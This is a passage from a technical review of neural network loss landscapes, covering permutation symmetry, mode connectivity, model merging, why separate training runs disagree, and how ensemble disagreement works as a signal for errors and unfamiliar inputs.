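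In convolutional networks, Benzing's group still found a notable barrier in most of the settings they tried, including with wide networks. The barrier grew with the learning rate and was largest when training was nearly unstable. They conclude that separate runs of these networks can find solutions that differ by more than the order of their units. Kwok's group also found that aligning units did not remove the barriers in their perturbation experiments. The hypothesis is still unproven in general, and *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) still calls it a conjecture.

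Even where the permutation hypothesis holds, different runs can learn different functions. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its predictions. If two wide networks separated by a loss barrier disagree on 4% of the test images, they still disagree on the same 4% after reordering removes the barrier, so the barrier can't have caused the disagreement.

### Transformers

Reordering alone works poorly for transformers, the design behind current language models, because their weights can change in many more ways without changing the function. An attention layer, for example, multiplies "query" weights by "key" weights to determine which parts of a text influence each other. Doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights leaves the product unchanged. There are infinitely many such changes but only finitely many orderings.

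Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used four classes of changes:

| Class | What it does | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorders units | Most feed-forward layers |
| Semi-permutation | Reorders units and can split one into weighted parts | Attention heads, layers with relu |
| Orthogonal | Rotates or reflects the internal coordinates | The main channel that passes information between layers |
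| Invertible | Applies any linear change that a later layer can undo | The query–key and value–output weights within an attention head |

With these changes, they found the first lines with little or no loss barrier between independently trained vision transformers and between independently trained GPT-2 language models.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended this to larger models. Earlier methods kept one network fixed and adjusted the other to fit it, but Li and Shen adjusted both at once, choosing the continuous changes, such as rotations, that gave the lowest loss along the line between the two networks. For language models with 160 million weights, the barrier nearly disappeared. A large vision transformer kept more than 69% accuracy on ImageNet along the whole line, and language models with over a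 billion weights had only small barriers. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) summarizes the general pattern, which is that straight lines between raw weights typically fail but often work once one accounts for the symmetries.

A barrier between two large models therefore often comes from how they happen to store what they have learned. These methods search directly for a low-loss line, so they can succeed even if the two models have learned different things. Like reordering, the changes they make don't alter either model's predictions.

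### Wide networks with no barrier

Sufficiently wide networks may not need their units reordered before their weights are averaged. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* reports that averaging the weights of two independently trained networks without reordering works better as the networks get wider. For a ResNet with 32 times the normal width on CIFAR-10, the averaged network's accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points below that of the original networks. Reordering the units by weight matching first increased the drop to 5.1 points. Randomly shuffling the units before averaging did little harm.

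A version of the earlier example with four hidden units shows how this is possible. Suppose network A uses the first two units to compute relu(x) − relu(−x) and sets all weights of the other two to 0, while network B does the reverse. Averaging the networks gives all four units weights of half the original size. Each pair then contributes 0.25x, so the total output is 0.5x, whereas the averaged two-unit network output 0. If the label depends only on whether the output is positive or negative, averaging doesn't change any predictions.

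Something similar seems to happen in very wide networks. Each trained network relies on a small fraction of its hidden units, and two networks mostly rely on different ones, so their average contains both with little interference. The signals shrink by half at every layer, which makes the averaged network underconfident, but scaling up the final scores can correct this. The effect requires strong weight decay, which keeps most units nearly inactive. With much weaker weight decay, large barriers reappeared.

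In this situation, the midpoint behaves almost exactly like an ensemble of the two networks, because its final scores are proportional to the average of theirs. If network A labels an image "cat" and network B labels it "dog", the midpoint gives the label with the highest combined score. Two networks can therefore disagree on an input without a loss barrier between them.

### Separately trained networks that share a basin

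Ordinary-sized networks can also disagree when no loss barrier separates them, as Frankle's CIFAR-10 copies and the networks along the low-loss path that Fort's group built do. But CIFAR-10 is a fairly easy task, and a disagreement rate doesn't show whether the differences would help an ensemble.

Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Good is a Single Basin?* by building ensembles of five networks that all share a basin. They trained ResNets and small vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

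Reordering the neurons in an ordinary ensemble did not achieve this, though it would have been the most convenient method because it leaves the predictions intact. Lion's group blended the weights of all five members in random proportions. On CIFAR-100, the blends were on average 68 percentage points less accurate than the members. Aligning every member with the first reduced the gap to 45 points, and aligning all of them with each other reduced it to 41. This fits the earlier evidence that reordering requires very wide networks, since their ResNet was only about four times as wide as the standard one.

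They therefore split one training run into five once the network had settled into a basin, as in Frankle's experiment. On CIFAR-100, they split the run after 40 of 190 passes through the data. Blends of the five networks' weights were slightly more accurate than the individual networks, so all five shared a basin.

A second version added knowledge from other basins, using a technique called distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's probabilities:

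1. Train an ordinary ensemble from separate random starts.
2. Return to an early snapshot of the first member, saved after it had settled on its basin.
3. Continue training from this snapshot once for each of the other members, imitating that member's probabilities as well as learning the correct labels.

The resulting networks stayed in the first member's basin. The table shows the accuracy of all three kinds of ensemble:

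| Network and data | Ordinary ensemble | Single basin | Single basin, taught by other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.43% | 94.17% | 94.46% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 78.15% | 75.92% | 77.56% |
| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 62.85% | 59.83% | 62.61% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 85.10% | 84.28% | 84.55% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 59.88% | 57.81% | 58.70% |
| Vision transformer, Tiny ImageNet | 44.05% | 39.50% | 42.31% |

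Staying in one basin lowered results only slightly on CIFAR-10 but by two to five points on the harder data sets. On CIFAR-100, teaching recovered about three quarters of the lost points for the ResNet but less than half for the vision transformer.

Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin contains networks diverse enough for a strong ensemble, even if they are hard to find without help from other basins. However, teaching also made the individual networks better, and this accounts for more of the improvement than one might think. The figures for the ResNet on CIFAR-100 are:

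| Ensemble | Average member | Ensemble | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.44% | 78.15% | 4.71 points |
| Ordinary, with the same teaching | 75.20% | 78.42% | 3.22 points |
| Single basin | 73.53% | 75.92% | 2.39 points |
| Single basin, taught | 75.33% | 77.56% | 2.23 points |

Teaching raised the accuracy of the average single-basin member by 1.8 points, but the gain from averaging fell slightly in all six combinations of network and data. There is no sign in these figures that the taught networks complemented each other more.

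Lion's group argues that teaching does not simply improve any ensemble, because the same teaching raised the ordinary ensemble's accuracy by only 0.27 points. This reasonably suggests that the single-basin networks gained something they would otherwise have lacked. But among taught ensembles, the ordinary one still gained a point more from averaging. The experiment shows that networks in one basin can come close to an ordinary ensemble in accuracy, though it gives less support to the idea that they can be equally diverse.

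These results seem to conflict with those of Fort's group, who found little variety around a single solution. The results probably differ because the networks separated at different points in training. Fort and colleagues mostly sampled around a network that had finished training, whereas Lion and colleagues let their networks separate early and then trained each for a long time. A basin can be very wide, so samples close to one finished network cover only a small part of it.

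### Basins and strategies in language models

In some fine-tuned language models, different basins correspond to different behaviour. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the training data.

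Models can do well on this task by using shortcuts, such as predicting that one sentence follows from another if it contains the same words. This usually works, but it fails when the first sentence is "The nurse called the driver" and the second is "The driver called the nurse". Juneja's group tested the copies on a diagnostic set of such misleading pairs, in which the second sentence never follows from the first. They also measured the barrier between every two copies, using only the ordinary test data, and grouped copies with low barriers between them.

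Two groups emerged:

| Group | Accuracy on ordinary test data | Accuracy on misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 84.4% | 30.1% |
| Smaller group (12 copies) | 83.9% | 9.6% |

The groups were almost equally accurate on ordinary data, but a typical copy from one group must disagree with a typical copy from the other on at least a fifth of the misleading pairs. The smaller group seemed to treat sentences as unordered collections of words. The larger group relied more on grammar, but it had shortcuts of its own and was still wrong on most of the misleading pairs.

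Differences in unit order probably don't explain these barriers. When Juneja and colleagues applied weight matching within each attention head, the best order was the existing one. This makes sense because all copies started from the same pretrained weights, so their units were already aligned.

The basins also seemed to trap models during training. Juneja's group tracked copies as they trained on a second task, recognising whether two questions mean the same thing. Some that began near the boundary between the groups drifted towards the larger one, while those deep inside either group moved further in. The barriers between half-trained models may therefore help predict which shortcuts the finished models will use.

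However, the match between basins and strategies was looser in other cases:

- On the question task, the two groups differed by only 1.2 points on the diagnostic set (on a scale of 0 to 100), and accuracy on ordinary data predicted the barriers better than the diagnostic results did.
- On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, 47 of 48 copies formed one group. The remaining copy did better than the others on unfamiliar sentences.
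- RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size but no clear groups.

Copies that shared a basin could still behave very differently. In the larger group of the first experiment, the standard deviation of accuracy on misleading pairs was 11 points. Distance between the weights separated the strategies about as well as the barriers did. Juneja and colleagues therefore consider it possible that basins keep models far apart, and that this distance matters most for their behaviour.

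They also connected a model from each group by a curved path with nearly constant loss on ordinary data. Models along much of the path did poorly on the misleading pairs, even though one end was a model from the better group. Networks can therefore change their behaviour on unusual inputs without crossing a loss barrier.

### Why separate starts still work best

A loss barrier between two networks is neither sufficient nor necessary for them to make different predictions. Still, training networks from different random weights remains the easiest way to get a diverse ensemble, and several attempts to get the same diversity from a single run have fallen short.

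Lion's group trained a network as usual, then continued at a constant learning rate and saved five versions at long intervals, using the same total training time as five separate runs. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble of these versions reached 94.00% accuracy, close to the ordinary ensemble's 94.43%. On CIFAR-100, it reached 74.95%, about three points below the ordinary ensemble and only a point and a half above a typical single network.

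Fort and colleagues tested a method designed to reach several distinct solutions in one run. It repeatedly raises the learning rate to push the network away from its current solution, then lowers it so the network can settle. The networks from different cycles were fairly diverse, but networks from separate runs were significantly more diverse on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Fort and colleagues suspect that the shared starting point limits diversity.

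Barriers and disagreement probably appear together because both increase when runs separate early. When Lion and colleagues varied the point at which their networks separated, networks that separated earlier made more diverse predictions and lost more accuracy when their weights were blended. Runs with separate random starts share only the data and the training recipe from the first step. Their taught ensembles show that a single basin contains ensembles nearly as accurate as ordinary ones, but building one required training an ordinary ensemble first.

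## Why the differences show up on atypical inputs

A loss barrier is a property of a pair of networks, so it can't explain why they agree on one photograph and disagree on another. The original source of the difference between the networks doesn't explain this either, since a tiny change to one weight can cause almost as much disagreement as a new random seed.

Whether independently trained networks disagree on an input must depend on how strongly the training data constrain the prediction for that input. At least three mechanisms contribute: the data leave some combinations of weights free to vary, some inputs lie close to the boundary between two classes, and different runs learn different features.

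### Directions the training data leave free

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results. Write its prediction for an input x as w · x, and suppose that it has more weights than training examples. For a training input xᵢ with target yᵢ, half the squared error has the gradient

(w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

which is a multiple of xᵢ itself. Each training step therefore moves the weights along some combination of the training inputs, and never in a direction perpendicular to all of them.

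If training reaches zero error, the final weights are

w_final = P_N w₀ + w_data.

Here w₀ is the vector of initial weights, and P_N keeps only the part of a vector that is perpendicular to every training input. The vector w_data is the only combination of the training inputs that fits all the targets, so it is the same in every run. Predictions at x can then differ only through the surviving part of the initial weights. If each initial weight is an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation α,

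variance of the prediction at x = α² ‖P_N x‖²,

where ‖P_N x‖ is the length of the part of x that is perpendicular to all the training inputs.

Suppose the only training input is (1, 0), with a target of 1. Training brings the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at its random starting value:

| Input | Length of the perpendicular part | Variance across runs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.64α² |
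| (0, 1) | 1 | α² |
| (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The input (10, 0) is the farthest in the table from the training example, but every run predicts exactly 10 for it. Disagreement depends on how much of an input points in a direction the training data never covered, and distance alone doesn't determine that.

The loss in this example is ½(w₁ − 1)², which is zero along the line w₁ = 1. All runs finish on that line, so no barrier separates any two of them. They still disagree about the input (0, 1), so disagreement on outliers doesn't require separate basins.

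Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, checked the variance formula on linear models with 60 weights and 20 training examples. The variance of ensembles of 256 models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%, over initial scales that differed by a factor of about 300. Because the user chooses α, Young doubts that this variance measures epistemic uncertainty.

The same thing happens in some nonlinear networks. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) analyzes two-layer networks trained on data confined to a flat subspace, such as a plane within three-dimensional space. Training does not change the parts of the first-layer weights perpendicular to that subspace, so they keep their initial values.

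Both results assume training without weight decay, which shrinks even the weights that the data never affect. With a constant learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies those weights by 0.99995, so about 9% of their initial value is left after 49,000 steps.

In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, adding weight decay to real networks reduced their disagreement on CIFAR-10 from 8.4% to 5.7%. This is weak evidence for the mechanism because the error rate fell almost as much, from 8.4% to 6.0%, and better accuracy could explain most of the change.

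In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) ran the most direct test in a nonlinear network. They trained a network with one hidden layer on small images of handwritten digits and calculated how a slight change to its 4,810 initial weights would alter the final ones. Training left changes almost intact along about 3,000 independent directions, magnified them along about 500, and reduced them along about 750.

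Belrose and Scherlis then shifted the trained weights along these directions. Shifts along the 3,000 directions that training left unchanged had almost no effect on predictions for ordinary test digits, but they changed predictions for white noise about as much as shifts along other directions did. They also clearly changed predictions for digits with inverted colours. When the network was trained on white noise instead of digits, training changed the weights along almost every direction. The unchanged directions therefore seem to exist because real images cover only a small part of the space of possible pixel patterns.

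Free directions therefore explain disagreement on very strange inputs better than disagreement on hard test images. Disagreement on test images more likely comes from the directions in which training magnifies small differences, since shifts along those directions did change test predictions. However, Belrose and Scherlis averaged the effect over the whole test set, which could hide a large effect on a few unusual digits.

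### Wide networks

In a very wide network, each weight changes so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear model. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, used this to extend the argument. After full training with squared error, the network's prediction is approximately

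f(x) = f₀(x) + Q(x)(Y − f₀(X)).

Here f₀ is the function the network computes with its random initial weights, X is the set of training inputs, and Y is their targets. The difference Y − f₀(X) is the correction needed at each training input, and Q(x) determines how much of each correction carries over to x. The corrections cancel the random initial output completely at training inputs, but leave much of it at inputs that have little in common with the training data.

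In the limit of infinite width, Q is the same for every run, and the variance across runs is

K(x, x) + Q(x) K(X, X) Q(x)ᵀ − 2 Q(x) K(X, x),

where K gives the covariance of the initial outputs at two inputs. In the earlier example with the training input (1, 0), the correction carries over to (0.6, 0.8) with a weight of 0.6. The formula then gives α²(1 + 0.36 − 0.72) = 0.64α², as before.

The formula for this disagreement doesn't contain the labels Y, so the disagreement can reveal that an input is unfamiliar but not that it is ambiguous. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a clear example. Random network distillation uses only the training inputs to train a network to imitate a second network with random weights, then measures the imitation error on a new input. In the infinite-width limit, this error has the same distribution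 as the variance of a deep ensemble, even though the calculation uses no real labels.

In networks of finite width, Q also varies between runs because the random initial weights affect how corrections spread from one input to another. Kobayashi's group separated the two sources of variation by training 300 networks with 512 hidden units on a star-shaped set of points in a plane. Variance from the initial outputs increased with distance from the points, while variance from differences in Q depended on the angle to them. The contribution from Q shrinks in proportion to 1/width but was still noticeable in fairly wide networks.

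The theory works less well for networks used in practice. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the probability that an ensemble's variance is higher on a random unfamiliar image than on a random familiar one. For small fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing, this probability was 0.974. Removing the random initial output from each network lowered it to 0.924. But for a large ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with the usual classification loss, removing the initial output changed the probability by at most 0.004 across five image collections, so leftover initial outputs can't be the main reason disagreement reveals unfamiliar images in that network.

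### Closeness to the decision boundary

A difference between two runs changes the label only if it is large enough to move the input across a decision boundary, the surface where two classes have equal scores. Suppose only two classes are plausible, and let the margin be the score of one minus the score of the other. If the margin varies across runs according to a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, a run predicts the first class with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Two independent runs then disagree with probability

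2 Φ(m/s) (1 − Φ(m/s)).

| Average margin | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| s | 0.27 |
| 2s | 0.04 |
| 3s | 0.003 |

The same amount of variation between runs can therefore make them disagree on the label of one input but not another. In the linear example, suppose α = 1 and the label depends on whether the prediction is positive. The predictions for (0.6, 0.8) and (3, 0.8) have the same variance across runs, but their averages are 0.6 and 3. Two runs disagree on the label of (0.6, 0.8) with probability 0.35 and almost never disagree on the label of (3, 0.8).

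This also explains why networks disagree on ambiguous inputs, which free directions cannot explain. A digit that looks like both a 4 and a 9 can resemble thousands of training examples, so s is small, but m may be even smaller. A rare kind of animal may have a larger m, but s is probably also large because few training examples resemble it.

Bhojanapalli's group proved a related limit that doesn't assume a normal distribution. A network's margin is the gap between its two highest class probabilities. Two networks can disagree on the label only if the total difference between their probabilities is greater than the smaller of their margins.

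One method in their experiments added a loss term that rewards confident predictions, which should widen the gaps. It lowered disagreement on ImageNet only from 15.2% to 14.9%. This makes sense if the extra confidence mostly multiplies all scores by the same factor, because then m and s grow together and m/s stays the same.

The other method trained two networks side by side and penalised differences between their predicted probabilities. Bhojanapalli's group kept one network from each pair and measured disagreement between the kept networks. On CIFAR-100, disagreement fell by about a third, from 26.8% to 17.7%, while the error rate fell by only about an eighth. The drop in disagreement was therefore much larger than better accuracy would explain.

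The margin in this calculation differs from the distance to the boundary in pixels. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images for the smallest changes that alter the network's label. They found the nearest point on the boundary, then looked for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and repeated this up to 50 times. For a normally trained network, the changes became visible only beyond about the fiftieth direction.

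Many images are therefore close to a boundary in this sense, including ones on which independent runs would agree. Relative distances may still be informative, since Carlini's group found that less robust examples caused more disagreement. But a small deliberate change that flips the label does not show that retraining would flip it too.

### Different features and memorised exceptions

Neither of these mechanisms explains why a run's margin is positive for one image and negative for another. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, attribute this to redundancy in the data. A network can recognise a car by its wheels, headlights or windows, and most photographs show all of these. A network that has learned only the wheels recognises the car in most photographs but may fail when the car is seen from the front.

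Their thought experiment has two classes with two features each. In 80% of the examples, both features of the correct class are clearly visible, and in the other 20% only one is. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The network quickly learns one feature per class. Which one it learns depends on its random initial weights, with equal chances.
2. It now classifies 90% of the training examples correctly: all those with both features, and half of those with only one. These examples contribute almost nothing to further weight changes.
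3. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network the missing features, so it memorises them individually, using details such as noise.

The network reaches 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new data. Memorising the exceptions doesn't help with new examples that lack the same feature, because their noise is different.

All runs agree on new examples that show both features. On each example with only one feature, half the runs are right, so two runs disagree with probability 0.5. The disagreement rate over all examples is therefore 10%, equal to the error rate. The votes are also calibrated, since half of the examples with evenly split votes belong to each class.

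The thought experiment provides one possible reason why separate runs are often roughly calibrated. But this explanation depends on an even split of runs between the two features. If 80% of runs learned the wheels and 20% the headlights, the error rate would still be 10%, but the disagreement rate would be only 6.4%.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved a general version for a two-layer convolutional network, with many classes and a small share μ of single-feature examples. A trained network fits all its training data but has an error rate of about μ/2 on new data. Averaging the outputs of enough networks reduces the error rate to at most 0.001μ, because together they have learned all the features.

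They also compared real networks with linearised ones, which can only combine features fixed by their random initial weights. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100:

| Type of network | One network | Ensemble of ten | Ten trained jointly as one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised ResNet | 31.9% (best of ten) | 38.3% | 41.5% |
| Ordinary 34-layer ResNet | 71.7% (average) | 76.9% | 68.9% |

An ensemble of linearised networks does better than a single one because it has more features to combine, and training the networks jointly uses those features even better. For ordinary networks, joint training does worse than training a single network, so the ensemble's advantage can't come from size alone. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that understanding ordinary ensembles requires studying how networks learn features, a process that the linear approximation for very wide networks leaves out.

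Another experiment shows that random starts and a complicated loss landscape are not enough to produce a strong ensemble. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten networks from separate random starts to imitate an ensemble's probabilities. The landscape was as complicated as before, but averaging these networks raised accuracy by only 2.0 percentage points, versus 5.2 for the original networks. They attribute the smaller gain to the extra information in the ensemble's probabilities, which taught every network most of the features.

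Jordan found that a network's results on different test images are nearly independent across training runs, which conflicts with the simplest version of this account. If success on several images depends on whether the network learned to recognize wheels, its results on those images should be correlated. For example, if half of runs learned to recognize wheels and two images both depended on it, both would be correct in 50% of runs, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

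The account can still be right if a network learns only some of a very large number of features, each of which matters for only a few images. That would fit Feldman and Zhang's finding that accuracy on many rare test images depends strongly on a single memorised training image. It would also mean that memorised exceptions contain more useful information than the noise in the thought experiment. Broad features do seem to matter in some cases, such as the BERT models, some of which used word order while others ignored it.

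### Decision regions near the data and far from it

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) mapped decision boundaries between images in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*. They took three CIFAR-10 images at a time, blended them in varying proportions to form a plane, and recorded the label a network gave each of 2,500 points on it. The maps from different runs of the same design looked very similar. Maps from different designs often differed clearly, although those from the various convolutional designs resembled one another.

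Two 18-layer ResNets gave the same label to 83.7% of the blended points, and two vision transformers to 75.1%. The ResNets had a test accuracy of 95.3%, so they can disagree on at most 9.4% of ordinary test images. They disagreed on 16.3% of the blended points, which suggests that networks disagree more on points between real images than on the images themselves.

Similarity between runs also depended on network width and label quality. Somepalli's group gave random wrong labels to 20% of the training images and trained ResNets of many widths. Very narrow networks could not fit the wrong labels and networks of normal width did, but both had smooth maps that were similar from run to run.

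At an intermediate width, about a sixth of normal, the networks had just enough capacity to fit most of the training data. Their decision regions broke into many small fragments that differed between runs, and test error peaked. The effect was barely noticeable with correct labels.

The wider networks fitted the same wrong labels with fewer fragments, so the extra fragments were not needed to fit them. In networks of normal width, mislabelled training images lay near the middle of their assigned regions, but at the critical width they lay just inside the edge. In the margin calculation, m was therefore small and s was large for many inputs at once.

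Far from the data, the maps were smooth again. For images made of random or shuffled pixels, each network gave large areas the same label. One convolutional network labeled all the random images "bird". Somepalli and colleagues also proved that a network whose output changes slowly must give nearly the same output for almost all random images.

This proof guarantees little about ordinary networks. It assumes that the output changes by at most L/√n times the distance between two images, where n is the number of pixel values. With L = 10 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it guarantees that at least 92% of random images have outputs within 0.1 of the median. But if changing every value by about 0.018 can shift the output by 0.5, L must be at least 28, which is too large for the proof to guarantee anything. The maps are therefore better evidence than the proof.

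A uniform region in one network also doesn't mean that two networks agree there, since each could settle on a different label. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight data sets and found that predictions usually moved towards one constant output as inputs became less like the training data. For classifiers, that output was close to the class frequencies in the training data, the best guess without seeing the input. These frequencies are the same for every run, which is a reason to expect similar probabilities from different networks.

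This seems to happen because trained weights respond mainly to patterns in the training data. The signal from an unfamiliar input weakens from layer to layer, until the output depends mostly on the biases, which are constants the network adds regardless of the input. By contrast, the linear model's weights in unfamiliar directions keep their random initial size, so its disagreement grows without limit in those directions.

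Distance from the training data doesn't guarantee disagreement, but unfamiliar images don't always produce similar probabilities either. In Fort's experiment, CIFAR-10 networks differed greatly on house numbers. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool a network, and they don't know in advance when the pattern of similar probabilities will hold.

When predictions move towards the class frequencies, counting label disagreements can be misleading. If all classes are equally common, each gets nearly the same probability, so two networks can give different labels even though their mutual-information score is close to zero.

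## How well disagreement detects errors and unfamiliar inputs

Networks from separate training runs disagree more on unusual inputs on average, but the correlation is weak. An ensemble also takes several times as much compute as a single network, which already gives a confidence with every answer. As a warning signal, disagreement is worth the extra compute only if it detects errors or unfamiliar inputs that a single network's confidence misses.

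### From a score to a decision

To use disagreement as a warning, one proceeds as follows:

1. Train M networks from different random starts.
2. Run each new input through all of them and compute a score from their outputs, such as the mutual-information score or the variance of their probabilities.
3. Rank the inputs by this score.
4. Choose a threshold. Below it, the system gives the ensemble's averaged prediction. Above it, the system abstains or asks a person.

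The disagreement threshold has to come from familiar data, because the unfamiliar inputs aren't known in advance. A common choice is the value that 95% of familiar inputs stay below, which limits false alarms to 5% of familiar inputs.

The usual measure of a ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which requires no threshold. It is the probability that a random input that should be flagged has a higher score than a random input that shouldn't. Suppose three familiar images have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.3 and 0.5. The unfamiliar image has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

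A warning may be needed for inputs the ensemble misclassifies or for inputs from a different source than the training data. A score may detect one kind well and the other poorly. For example, the ensemble is likely to misclassify a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, even when the digit comes from the same source as the training data.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.90 means that 43% of unfamiliar inputs fall below the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. Many studies therefore also report this miss rate.

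Selective prediction tests how much an ensemble's error rate falls when it abstains on the inputs with the highest disagreement scores. Suppose an ensemble makes 100 errors on 1,000 images, and 70 of them are among the 200 images with the highest scores. If it abstains on those 200, it makes 30 errors on the other 800, so its error rate falls from 10% to 3.75%. Abstaining on 200 random images would leave the error rate at about 10%. Repeating the calculation for every score threshold gives a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate on answered inputs against the share of inputs answered.

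### Better averages and informative disagreement

Discussions of ensembles often merge the claim that averaging several networks improves predictions and their confidence estimates with the claim that disagreement between the networks carries information that a single network's confidence lacks. Averaging alone can make an ensemble better at spotting errors, so better error detection doesn't establish that disagreement carries this extra information.

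Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separate the two effects with a simple measure of uncertainty:

U(P) = 1 − Σ P(c)².

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. As with entropy, the ensemble's total uncertainty has two parts:

U(averaged prediction) = variance across members + average U of the members.

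The variance here is summed over all classes. If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a U of 0.50. Of this, 0.18 comes from the members' own uncertainty and 0.32 from their disagreement.

Averaging the members' predictions also gives a Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, that is lower than the members' average score by exactly the variance. If the first class is correct, the two members score 0.02 and 1.62, or 0.82 on average, while the ensemble scores 0.50. The difference is again 0.32, and it would be the same if the second class were correct. The ensemble therefore scores better than its average member whenever the members disagree. But this holds for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, so it doesn't make disagreement a sign of unfamiliarity.

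### Ensembles under dataset shift

The historical case for ensembles rests largely on one benchmark. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with several methods that require less computation, using images, text and online advertising data. These methods included temperature scaling, which divides a network's final scores by a constant chosen on held-out data to correct its confidence, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random hidden units switched off and averages the results.

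Ovadia's group trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of intensity. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion increased. Ensembles remained the most accurate, and under strong distortion they were also the best calibrated. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted test images but much less well on heavily distorted ones. On the shifted advertising data, it made the probabilities worse than those of an uncorrected network.

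The text experiment was closer to a test of abstaining. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on ten newsgroup topics and tested them on a mix of posts that included ten other topics. Only the ensembles consistently had higher entropy on the new topics, and they were the most accurate at a given level of confidence.

Other methods sometimes outperformed ensembles. On handwritten digits, a Bayesian neural network was the least accurate method on ordinary images but the best under strong distribution shift. Most methods were highly confident about images that weren't digits. On the advertising data, Monte Carlo dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles once more than 60% of the categorical values had been replaced at random.

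These results support the claim about averaging. Ovadia et al. used the confidence and entropy of the averaged prediction, and did not test whether disagreement between members adds information beyond each member's own uncertainty.

### Ensembles and larger single networks

Abe and colleagues trained ten five-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then compared the variance between members on familiar and shifted images. As expected, the variance was higher on the shifted images.

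They then compared only images on which the members were equally uncertain individually. Among these, the difference in variance between familiar and shifted images was only a few percentage points or not statistically significant, across many architectures and kinds of shift. So if we already know how uncertain each member is, their disagreement adds almost no information about whether an image comes from the shifted data. Disagreement rises under shift because single networks become less certain, and less certain networks tend to disagree more.

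Disagreement could still be a useful signal in principle. When Abe's group used exact Bayesian inference, which is possible only for simple models, variance was higher on unfamiliar data even after they accounted for noise. They therefore warn against treating ensemble members as true samples from a Bayesian distribution over networks, or their variance as a clean measure of epistemic uncertainty.

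Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single small ResNet. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as one would expect between two ensembles of equal quality. Ensemble members thus disagree mostly on images where a bigger network would also do better.

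Ensembles were also no more robust to shifted data than single networks with the same accuracy on familiar data. They lay on the straight line that links single networks' accuracy on the two kinds of data, whereas unusually robust ensembles would lie above it. The coefficients of the lines for ensembles and single networks differed by at most 1%. The result also held for probability scores and calibration, and for ensembles that mixed different architectures.

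This seems to conflict with Ovadia and colleagues, who doubled the number of filters in their single networks and saw no improvement under medium or strong shift. But Abe and colleagues compared models that performed equally well, and doubling the filters probably didn't improve a single network enough to match an ensemble of ten. In practice, ensembling remains a dependable way to improve a model, and Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always easy.

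### Images from unknown classes

In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested images that belonged to no known class, unlike any of Abe's shifted images. They trained five 50-layer ResNets on 200 ImageNet classes and tried to separate ordinary test images from nine unfamiliar collections, including plants and animals, textures, medical images and random noise.

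They also tried a score called Energy. If v_c is a network's score for class c before softmax, then

Energy = −ln Σ exp(v_c).

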